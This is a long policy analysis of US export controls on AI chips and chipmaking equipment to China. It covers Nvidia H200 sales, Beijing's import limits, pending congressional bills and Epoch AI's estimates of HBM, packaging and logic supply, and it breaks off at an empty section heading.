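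McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, lists autonomous weapons and the simulation of nuclear and hypersonic systems as military uses. Feith's military examples are Israel's strikes on individual Iranian leaders in 2025, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian strategic aircraft, and the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The economic argument is partly about other countries' markets. McGuire found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and operated a large AI data centre outside China, but he argues that with more American chips, Chinese cloud companies could offer subsidised data centres to developing countries.

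A Chinese university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The purchase weakens the usual objection to denying China chips, which is that the buyers are mostly internet companies and that licence conditions can rule out military use. It also casts doubt on the Commerce Department's claim that its conditions for the H200 "protected national security".

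The objection that armed forces may not need many chips is harder to answer. Feith does not show that the Israeli or Ukrainian operations depended on large amounts of computing power. If a few thousand chips are enough for such uses, no realistic control will prevent them. The military argument is more convincing for tasks such as cyberattacks, where having the most capable model could itself be an advantage.

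### How soon China could replace foreign supplies

China's ability to make its own chips depends on manufacturing equipment. Five companies hold 80 to 85% of the world market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers, are the hardest to copy. Only ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each of these machines has more than 100,000 parts and produces its light by firing a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin.

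The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Chinese factories rely on the previous type, deep ultraviolet (DUV), and must print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. McGuire said in November 2025 that China still could not make logic chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale. He thought a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably reach 90 nanometres, a process that dates from 2004. He also forecasts that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will fall further behind Nvidia through 2027, a claim that a later section tests.

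Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* object that denial speeds up replacement by giving China a reason to build what it used to buy. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance predates the chip rules. He says loosening the rules would "subsidize" that drive.

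Feith's reply shows that China would pursue self-sufficiency with or without the controls, but the controls may still affect its pace. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's spending on chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to estimates from the broker Bernstein in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. These estimates cover all chipmaking tools, and progress in the easier ones is weak evidence of progress in lithography. ASML's chief executive has said that China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines.

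### Whether denial preserves the lead

Because China makes so few advanced chips, imports could add greatly to its computing power. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow up to a million H200s, which would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. BIS approved nearly 900,000 chips, but few seem to have arrived, partly because Beijing restricted imports.

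Beijing's reluctance to accept American chips complicates the case for denying them. When China turned away the weaker H20, McGuire called this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", since any American chips would help. Yet Beijing has since held up the H200 too. Feith offers several explanations. Some officials may want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips, and others may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Chinese companies may also already be getting better chips through smuggling, renting and purchases abroad. An American ban adds little if Beijing is already blocking the chips to protect Huawei, and it fails to keep some chips out of Chinese companies' hands if they have other sources.

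Experts in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argue that controls can work despite some leakage, by making evasion expensive and keeping it small. One of them thinks technology that verifies a chip's location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels.

### Chips first, or memory and equipment first

McGuire's article on Huawei and the IFP report deal mainly with finished chips. A ban on these immediately limits the computing power China can add to train and run models. Others put chipmaking equipment first, as McGuire did in his testimony, where he called it the "single most decisive leverage point". An H200 adds only its own computing power, while a lithography machine helps make new chips for as long as it runs. Equipment controls also support the chip controls, because refusing to sell China a chip achieves little once China can make an equivalent.

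The argument for denying China chipmaking equipment also applies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because Chinese designers need it to turn their own logic dies into working AI chips. McGuire reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM.

Some people would therefore sell China a limited number of finished chips while tightening the controls on what goes into Chinese ones. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, opposes blanket chip bans but calls allied limits on equipment "far more effective". AI Frontiers explains how the two policies could fit together. The H200 sales were partly meant to take customers from Huawei, which works better if Huawei lacks the memory to make enough competitive chips. The memory inside an H200 is also of little use to Huawei, but this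 isn't true of every processor. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that Chinese buyers could remove it.

McGuire rejects this compromise. He argues that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand and can therefore sell every chip it makes, so American chips would add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei. The compromise makes more sense if Huawei has trouble finding buyers, or if competition from Nvidia would lead it to invest less in new designs.

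### What would count against the case

McGuire's forecasts are specific enough to test. Even in his generous scenario, Huawei makes four million chips in 2027, and he expects no Huawei chip to outperform the H200 before the last quarter of that year. Much higher output, or a chip that beats the H200 sooner, would undermine the claim that China cannot replace imports. The case for denying China chipmaking tools would be much weaker if Chinese factories made 5-nanometre chips in large numbers without EUV machines, or made advanced chips mostly with Chinese tools.

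The premise about computing power would fail if Chinese models kept pace with American ones while China's share of the world's computing power shrank. If distillation were the reason, the United States would have to restrict access to its models as well as its chips. Evidence of heavy smuggling would weaken the case for controls less at first, because supporters could call for stricter enforcement, as Feith does. But that answer would become less convincing if many chips still got through after tracking and the new limits on renting had taken effect.

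### What supporters want next

The most frequent request is to put CXMT on the Entity List. CXMT is China's leading DRAM maker and its main hope for domestic HBM. It is the only one of the country's four largest chip manufacturers not on the list, which includes SMIC, Huawei and the memory company YMTC. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China. McGuire says that listing CXMT's individual factories would make the existing controls on its equipment and technical support much easier to enforce.

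AI Frontiers also recommends controls on machines for hybrid bonding, which joins memory dies without solder bumps and makes the stack thinner. Future generations of HBM will probably need hybrid bonding, but the December 2024 rules did not cover the machines. Other tools it recommends controlling include the instruments that check whether layers line up and the plasma tools that cut wafers into dies.

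Supporters want new rules to come with little warning because of what happened before the last ones. American officials signalled for nine months that they would restrict HBM, then gave companies about a month before enforcing the rule. Chinese companies bought about 6 million Samsung stacks in the first period and another 7 million in the second:

13 million ÷ 8 stacks per chip ≈ 1.6 million Huawei Ascend 910C chips

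A stockpile of this size is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei ran short of memory in 2025. AI Frontiers would accept less agreement from allies in order to act faster.

China has also stockpiled lithography machines. In 2024 it bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. That was 70% of ASML's worldwide total. A ban on new sales would not affect these machines, but McGuire thinks China probably could not keep them running without ASML's maintenance. American companies have stopped servicing advanced Chinese factories, but allied companies still work on site at SMIC and Huawei. McGuire wants BIS to restrict this servicing and to end the allies' exemption from the foreign direct product rule until their controls match American ones. He would also ban sales to China of any tool that can process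 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced chips use, because officials cannot reliably tell which Chinese factory will end up with a machine.

Stricter rules would give BIS more to enforce. AI Frontiers supports a budget of $303 million for the agency, 60% more than it has now, and large rewards for whistleblowers.

### The bills before Congress

Supporters also want Congress to write controls into law. The president can trade away a regulation, as the H20 reversals and the suspended rule on affiliates showed. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the MATCH Act would make the controls on chipmaking equipment almost impossible to change.

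The bills had stalled for more than a year. Support grew after reports in late October 2026 about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

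| Bill | Main effect | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, gives Congress more oversight of licences and limits renting abroad | Leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill |
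| MATCH Act | Presses allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, then applies US controls to their companies if they do not | Leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House, but is not one of the three bills in the agreement |

None of the four measures is law yet. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. The White House has signalled support for some of them, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce*.

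Nvidia and other companies had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can report a processor's location.

Congressional review may be a weak check on the president. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced in the House, the Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block one by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto such a resolution, so stopping a sale the president wanted would usually take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

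The MATCH Act has met the most resistance. The Senate proposal allows 150 days for diplomacy, with a possible extension of 90, before the Commerce Department must act (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). It covers immersion DUV machines and some etching tools but exempts factories in China that American or allied companies control, according to CNAS (2026). Negotiators have already softened the part on servicing. The Senate proposal called for BIS to deny licences for this work, whereas the new version only requires permission. How much maintenance stops will therefore depend on how BIS reviews the applications.

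The Dutch government and the European Commission want Congress to drop the bill. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and such sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. The Hindustan Times article also warns that the bill could cause shortages outside AI, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are used in cars and consumer electronics, and needs DUV machines to expand production. McGuire would welcome slower growth in China's output of these older chips, because it would keep other countries from depending on China for them. He also points to the sales American toolmakers have lost to competitors in allied countries. Congressional investigators found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not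 supply.

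## The case for selling to China, and the case that controls wear out

Critics of export controls often merge two arguments. One is that selling older chips to China strengthens the American position, because developers who build on American technology come to depend on it. The other is that controls delay China only briefly, because a country that cannot buy a technology learns to make it or to manage with less. Someone can accept the second argument and still oppose sales because they think a lead of a few years is worth having. But critics who make either argument usually assume that China develops its own chips faster when the United States refuses to sell and more slowly when it sells. Events since mid-2025 allow a partial test of that assumption.

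### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the fullest case for selling in *Jensen Huang*, a long argument with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. Huang says that half of all AI developers are in China and that the United States should want them working on American chips. China also contributes more open models, whose weights anyone can download, than any other country, and so far developers have built them on Nvidia hardware. If those developers move to Huawei, Huang expects their models to run best on Huawei's chips. Buyers in the Middle East, Africa or Southeast Asia who adopt the models would then have a reason to buy the chips too. Huawei would also have the Chinese market largely to itself and could use the sales to grow. Huang would still give American customers the newest chips first and in the largest numbers.

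Trump administration officials made the same argument more bluntly. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to stay one step ahead of what China could build and to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", Quartz reported. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

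Five months later officials applied this reasoning to the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. They seem to have concluded that selling it while withholding Blackwell could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Lutnick had defended the H20 as only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, but the H200 was one generation behind the best, so pursuing the same hoped-for benefit now meant selling China much more powerful chips.

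### CUDA and the cost of switching

The dependence Huang and Lutnick have in mind comes mostly from software. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, includes libraries of ready-made routines for the operations AI models use most. Nvidia tunes these routines to its own hardware, so a company that switches to another maker's chips has to replace them, check that its models still give the same results, and recover the lost speed. Huang says that a driver can change car brands from one day to the next, but that most developers do not want to spend the time and money needed to switch computing platforms.

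AMD's experience suggests that he is right about ordinary buyers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared the best chip each company released each year. In 2025 AMD's was 12% faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic and had similar memory, yet Nvidia dominated the market. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of Nvidia's dominance to CUDA, which is more efficient and more widely supported than AMD's equivalent.

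The largest AI companies depend less on a single chip supplier. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that this takes a lot of work. He is right, but Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek have the engineers to do it, and their government wants them to. Small developers and foreign customers who run a model without modifying it probably depend on CUDA the most.

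High switching costs support arguments on both sides of the debate. They make losing access to Nvidia more damaging to Chinese companies in the short run, as supporters of controls intend. They also give a company that has moved to Huawei little reason to switch back, which is why Huang regards the loss of Chinese customers as lasting.

### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in China. Customers headquartered there provided $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Huang had estimated that China's AI chip market could reach $50 billion by 2026 (The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*). ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that Nvidia and AMD are the only American companies that gain commercially from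 exporting AI chips to China.

Huang's claims need checking because he has an interest in the outcome, but that does not make them false. His least convincing claim is that American research needs the money from Chinese sales. Nvidia earned roughly $90 billion from customers based elsewhere in that same quarter, so it can hardly be short of research money. The claim is more plausible for toolmakers such as ASML. Huang's claim that Nvidia's lost sales help a competitor grow is more convincing, although it depends on whether Huawei has chips left to sell. As described in the previous section, McGuire thinks Huawei can already sell every chip it makes.

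### Whether more chips would make a difference

Huang also argues that sales do the United States little harm because China already has the computing power it needs. It can make 7-nanometre chips, which he considers comparable to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and it has enough cheap electricity to run many slower chips in place of a few fast ones. He says Anthropic trained Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, on an amount and type of hardware that is "abundantly available in China".

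The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, finds this incoherent because Nvidia could not charge such high prices if large numbers of cheap, old chips were just as good. In the same interview, Huang said that China's researchers invent clever algorithms because they are "limited in compute".

When Patel raised a similar objection, Huang answered that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips because they are better and easier to program, but will use Huawei's if they have no other choice. This explains why they would buy from Nvidia, but better chips would still give them more computing power. The two men disagree about whether the extra power matters. Huang thinks China already has enough to train a dangerous model, while Patel thinks every addition matters because a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. Even if Huang is right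 about training, he did not explain why the number of copies China can run wouldn't matter.

### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

American sales can create dependence only if Chinese companies are free to buy, and since the summer of 2025 Beijing has limited that freedom. Some senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction "insulting", according to a Financial Times report relayed by OODA Loop, and the move away from foreign chips sped up. In August regulators steered state-backed buyers away from the H20, and many cancelled their contracts. Later that year Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026).

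Beijing also restricted purchases of the H200. After Trump approved it in December, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted and considered allowing imports only for companies that also invested in Chinese chips. In early January 2026 Beijing told companies to pause their orders while it considered making every buyer also purchase a quota of domestic chips. A week later it said they should buy H200s only when "necessary", without defining the word (The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026)). It also told customs agents not to let the chips in. One person who had been briefed called this "basically a ban for now", according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. By then Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each,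 or about $54 billion in total.

In July Beijing eased its limits slightly, planning to let leading AI companies buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they gave their reasons (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). That would be less than a tenth of what companies had ordered in January. The first deliveries under the new import licences came in August, but most of the chips that Washington had approved for each company had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

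These limits weaken the claim that sales create dependence. Officials at China's industry ministry believe Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for inference. Beijing can therefore keep that market for Huawei and other domestic companies, and import just enough H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. American sales would then fill China's most serious gap while taking few customers from Huawei. A purchase quota, such as one Chinese chip for every H200, would help Huawei even more, because each Nvidia sale would guarantee a sale for a Chinese competitor.

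Defenders of sales can reply that Beijing needs to restrict purchases only because Chinese companies prefer Nvidia. Zhang Yuchun, a general manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said in December 2025 that training leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia cards. Demand has stayed high since then. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked companies for their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia chip for professional computers that some executives expected to escape the American controls. ByteDance alone wanted about a million because Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could not meet its needs, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). By November Chinese companies were running short of Nvidia chips, both to buy legally and to rent abroad (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals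 for China*, 2026).

Huang blames Washington for much of the trouble. In an interview recorded shortly before his resignation, he called the restrictions a mistake that is "hard to unwind" (Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*). Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, agrees that the controls push Chinese companies towards local suppliers, but notes that Beijing has been discouraging them from buying Nvidia's chips. Some of Beijing's resistance may also be bargaining. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group said in January that Beijing was "pushing to see what bigger concessions they can get".

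Strong demand for Nvidia's chips does not mean China will stay dependent on them, because Beijing can allow more imports when domestic supply is short and fewer when it recovers. Sales might still slow the rate at which existing CUDA developers leave the platform, but that is a much more modest goal than Lutnick's, and it has to justify the same increase in China's computing power.

### How long a performance gap lasts

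Using data on 102 Nvidia data-centre chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest chip available in the United States with the fastest that Nvidia could legally sell to China. When China was limited to the H20, the fastest chip in the United States, the B300, had 23.6 times the H20's total processing performance. Approval of the H200 cut that ratio to 3.54 and the ratio for performance per dollar from 5.16 to 2.57. These figures assume that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip.

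A fixed limit becomes stricter as American chips improve. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.43 years. If that pace continued and Washington kept the limit at the H200's level, the ratio of 3.54 would double at the same rate. The controls would wear out only if China found other ways to catch up.

Del Sozzo and colleagues expect such a gap to close, and see "little current or historical evidence" that it would persist for long. Their only historical case is Britain, which banned exports of textile machinery and know-how during the first industrial revolution. The technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe, and Britain abolished the bans in the mid-nineteenth century. This shows that a technology can spread despite a ban, but not how long the ban delayed it. A five-year delay might have meant little to the textile trade, but it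 would matter a great deal if the next few years of AI development are as important as supporters of controls believe. EUV machines are also much harder to copy than textile machinery.

The study's present-day evidence is mixed. DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, with software that made up for the chips' slow links, and Chinese memory companies planned to ship HBM3 in 2026. But the study notes that Huawei's production capacity is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and it concludes that H200 sales could significantly improve China's ability to build frontier models. That would mean the gap in chip supply holds China back for as long as it lasts. Greater efficiency won't necessarily close the gap, since American companies can adopt the methods that Chinese labs publish and apply them to more chips.

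*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studies how programmers responded to the controls. It compares the number of forks of language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub before and after major American policy events, with activity in the United States as the benchmark. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to build on it. Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week on the Chinese side and by 0.012 on the American side. The difference was largest around the controls on advanced chips. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power.

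The American benchmark accounts for anything that affected both countries equally, such as a worldwide rise in interest in language models. It cannot rule out causes specific to China, including the government's promotion of open-source AI over the same period, and Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association. Forks also measure interest in software, not whether the controls changed the profits of Chinese companies or American suppliers, or led anyone to build better chips.

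### Whether China was already replacing foreign suppliers

China's effort to replace foreign chips began well before the controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces the current drive to 2014 and 2015 and puts public funding since then at about $150 billion (*China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*). The government wanted domestic production to meet 70% of the country's chip demand by the end of 2025, but it met only about 30%.

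For years Chinese chipmakers resisted buying Chinese equipment because foreign products were better. Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15% of their home market for chipmaking equipment. CSIS argues that the controls got chipmakers to buy Chinese tools, which subsidies had failed to do. A factory that might lose access to American machines has a reason to try Chinese ones, and its orders give the toolmaker revenue and experience. The Chinese share of the market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Bernstein's estimates, cited in the previous section, are lower but also show a steep rise.

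If the share would otherwise have stayed at 10 to 15%, the controls added 20 to 25 percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, because the subsidies would have continued anyway and Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese products. It also launched a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024. But some of this policy was a response to the controls, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

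Progress has been fastest in the less demanding technologies. Chinese companies supply 40% of the domestic market for etching and thin-film equipment, and CSIS thinks the overall gains probably come from sales to factories that make older kinds of chips. CSIS, too, finds that the controls have held China at 7 nanometres. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly developed an EUV machine, but the team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines.

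Figures for chipmaking tools are weak evidence of whether selling AI chips would slow Huawei, and the reopening of sales is a more direct test. If American restrictions were the main reason for China to buy domestic AI chips, the approvals of the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 in January 2026 should have reduced the pressure to do so. Instead Beijing limited purchases of both, and CSIS cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese companies will hold half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. The controls may have accelerated the switch to domestic chips, as Huang says, but lifting some of them has not reversed it so far. Even if the original restrictions were a mistake, selling chips now would give China more computing power without necessarily restoring Nvidia's old position there.

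## Which parts are scarce, and whether sales to China reduce American supply

Selling H200s to China could leave American companies with fewer chips, though the debate has so far been about what the chips do for China. The H200s that Nvidia builds for Chinese customers need logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging from the same suppliers as its newer models. Displacement, a lawful sale to one buyer that leaves less for another, happens only if at least one of these inputs is scarce and suppliers can't make enough for both buyers.

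### How Epoch AI estimates who uses the parts

Chip companies do not publish how many AI chips they make or how many parts they use. The research group Epoch AI estimates both for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing revenue by an assumed price. Its *Methodology* describes the calculation for Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to develop. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue for one quarter of 2026. Epoch subtracts 40% for networking products and assumes that TPUs bring in 85% of the rest, or about $5.5 billion. At the assumed price, that is roughly 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% range from 261,000 to 628,000.

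Some chips use up parts without producing revenue. After the US blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of the chips, which works out to 600,000 to 700,000 chips at production cost. Epoch counts these too, along with the unfinished and unsold chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories.

It then converts chips into parts, using the specifications of each design. For memory, the formula is:

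HBM spending = number of chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

Dividing by the yield accounts for stacks lost when packaging fails. Similar formulas give the number of logic wafers and packaging wafers, based on how many dies or packages fit on each wafer.

Finally, Epoch compares these totals with world supply. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from 3 and 5 nm chips by the price of a wafer and adds about a tenth for other foundries. For packaging, it uses analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity. It measures HBM in dollars, using Micron's market totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

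Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch runs a simulation that calculates the shares 10,000 times, each time using new values drawn from each input's plausible range. Epoch reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

Epoch AI now estimates that the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM supply and 87% of its CoWoS supply in 2025, but only 10% of its advanced logic. Its first estimate was over 90% of both HBM and CoWoS and about 12% of advanced logic. Nvidia alone used 69% of the HBM, up from 46% a year earlier. TrendForce puts Nvidia's share at 68%.

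The true share going to AI is probably higher, because the count leaves out other designers, such as Microsoft, Meta and Huawei, and any parts that Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold in stock. More importantly, a high share does not prove a shortage. HBM has few uses outside AI, so AI companies would buy most of it even in a glut. Showing scarcity requires other evidence, such as prices, unfilled orders and what buyers will do to secure supply.

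### From packaging to memory to logic

At the end of 2024 the tightest part was packaging. The four designers used almost all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, while more than a third of the world's HBM went elsewhere. A year later the position had reversed:

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January to March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
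| October to December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The two highest figures, 99% for CoWoS and 97% for HBM, are among the least certain because, as Epoch warns, both depend heavily on its assumptions about when factories used the parts. Epoch's annual figures are more reliable, and they also show HBM supply tightening, with the designers' share rising from 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025.

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000. Epoch AI's later data explorer puts the four designers' share at roughly 80 to 85% after the expansion. Stocks of chips packaged with the older CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025, but the supply of CoWoS-L, which Blackwell chips need, stayed tight.

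High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer partly because each new chip carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB on the H100. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the American export controls of December 2024 took effect, then largely dropped out of the market. The value of HBM that Epoch could not trace to the four American designers fell from about $2.65 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $940 million in the first quarter of 2025. The controls therefore probably shifted some memory from Chinese chips to American ones.

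HBM is now by far the largest cost in making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13 to 14%. Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. With every cost at one extreme of its range, HBM's share could have been 42 to 62% in early 2024 and 54 to 73% in late 2025. These ranges overlap, but an error in the method would probably shift both estimates in the same direction, so the rise is more reliable than either estimate.

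Logic capacity limited AI companies less than HBM did because they shared it with many other buyers. Phones, computers and networking equipment use advanced logic chips, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined. TSMC's advanced factories were busy, but an AI company that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them. HBM had almost no buyers outside AI, so the AI industry as a whole could get more only when memory companies added capacity.

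AI companies are less able to secure capacity by outbidding other customers as they move to TSMC's 3 nm process for Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take about 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for 3 nm wafers was three times what the company could supply.

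TSMC is converting some 5 nm production to 3 nm and building new factories. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm factory in Taiwan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, and moved its second Arizona factory up to the third quarter of 2027 (Zhang Yaqi 张雅琦, *台积电法说会*, 2026). Packaging supply could also tighten again. TSMC said that month that demand for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, remained strong (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

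### The memory shortage in late 2026

SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, forecast in its results for the third quarter of 2026 that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030 (SK Hynix, 2026). The company also said that customers wanted twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026).

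SK Hynix said its HBM and ordinary DRAM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes orders it is still negotiating (Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026)). Signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts typically run for five years, and prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

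These contracts are better evidence of scarcity than the forecast because the customers are committing their own money. Some buyers have reportedly even offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines.

New memory factories will take time to add supply. Each costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to bring into operation, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. SK Hynix plans to have its M15X plant at full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of a much larger site at Yongin in full operation in 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the major memory companies' new plants will not reach volume production until late 2027 or 2028. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of HBM demand at the end of 2027.

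The shortage has spread to ordinary DRAM, which competes with HBM for wafers. SK Hynix's DRAM prices rose by almost 30% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). MS Hwang, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, attributed the company's record profit mainly to ordinary DRAM and flash memory, though HBM prices were also rising (聯合新聞網's *SK海力士財報超狂* (2026)).

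Consumers pay part of the cost. By May, basic 5G phones in India cost about 30% more than in October, and Sony had raised the price of its PlayStation 5 by up to $150. Some American companies that cannot get enough ordinary DRAM are considering Chinese suppliers. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) describes this as a choice between short-term needs and longer-term concerns. One possible supplier is CXMT, the company that supporters of export controls most want on the Entity List, so the AI boom could bring it new American customers.

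### Scarcity until 2030 or a glut by 2028

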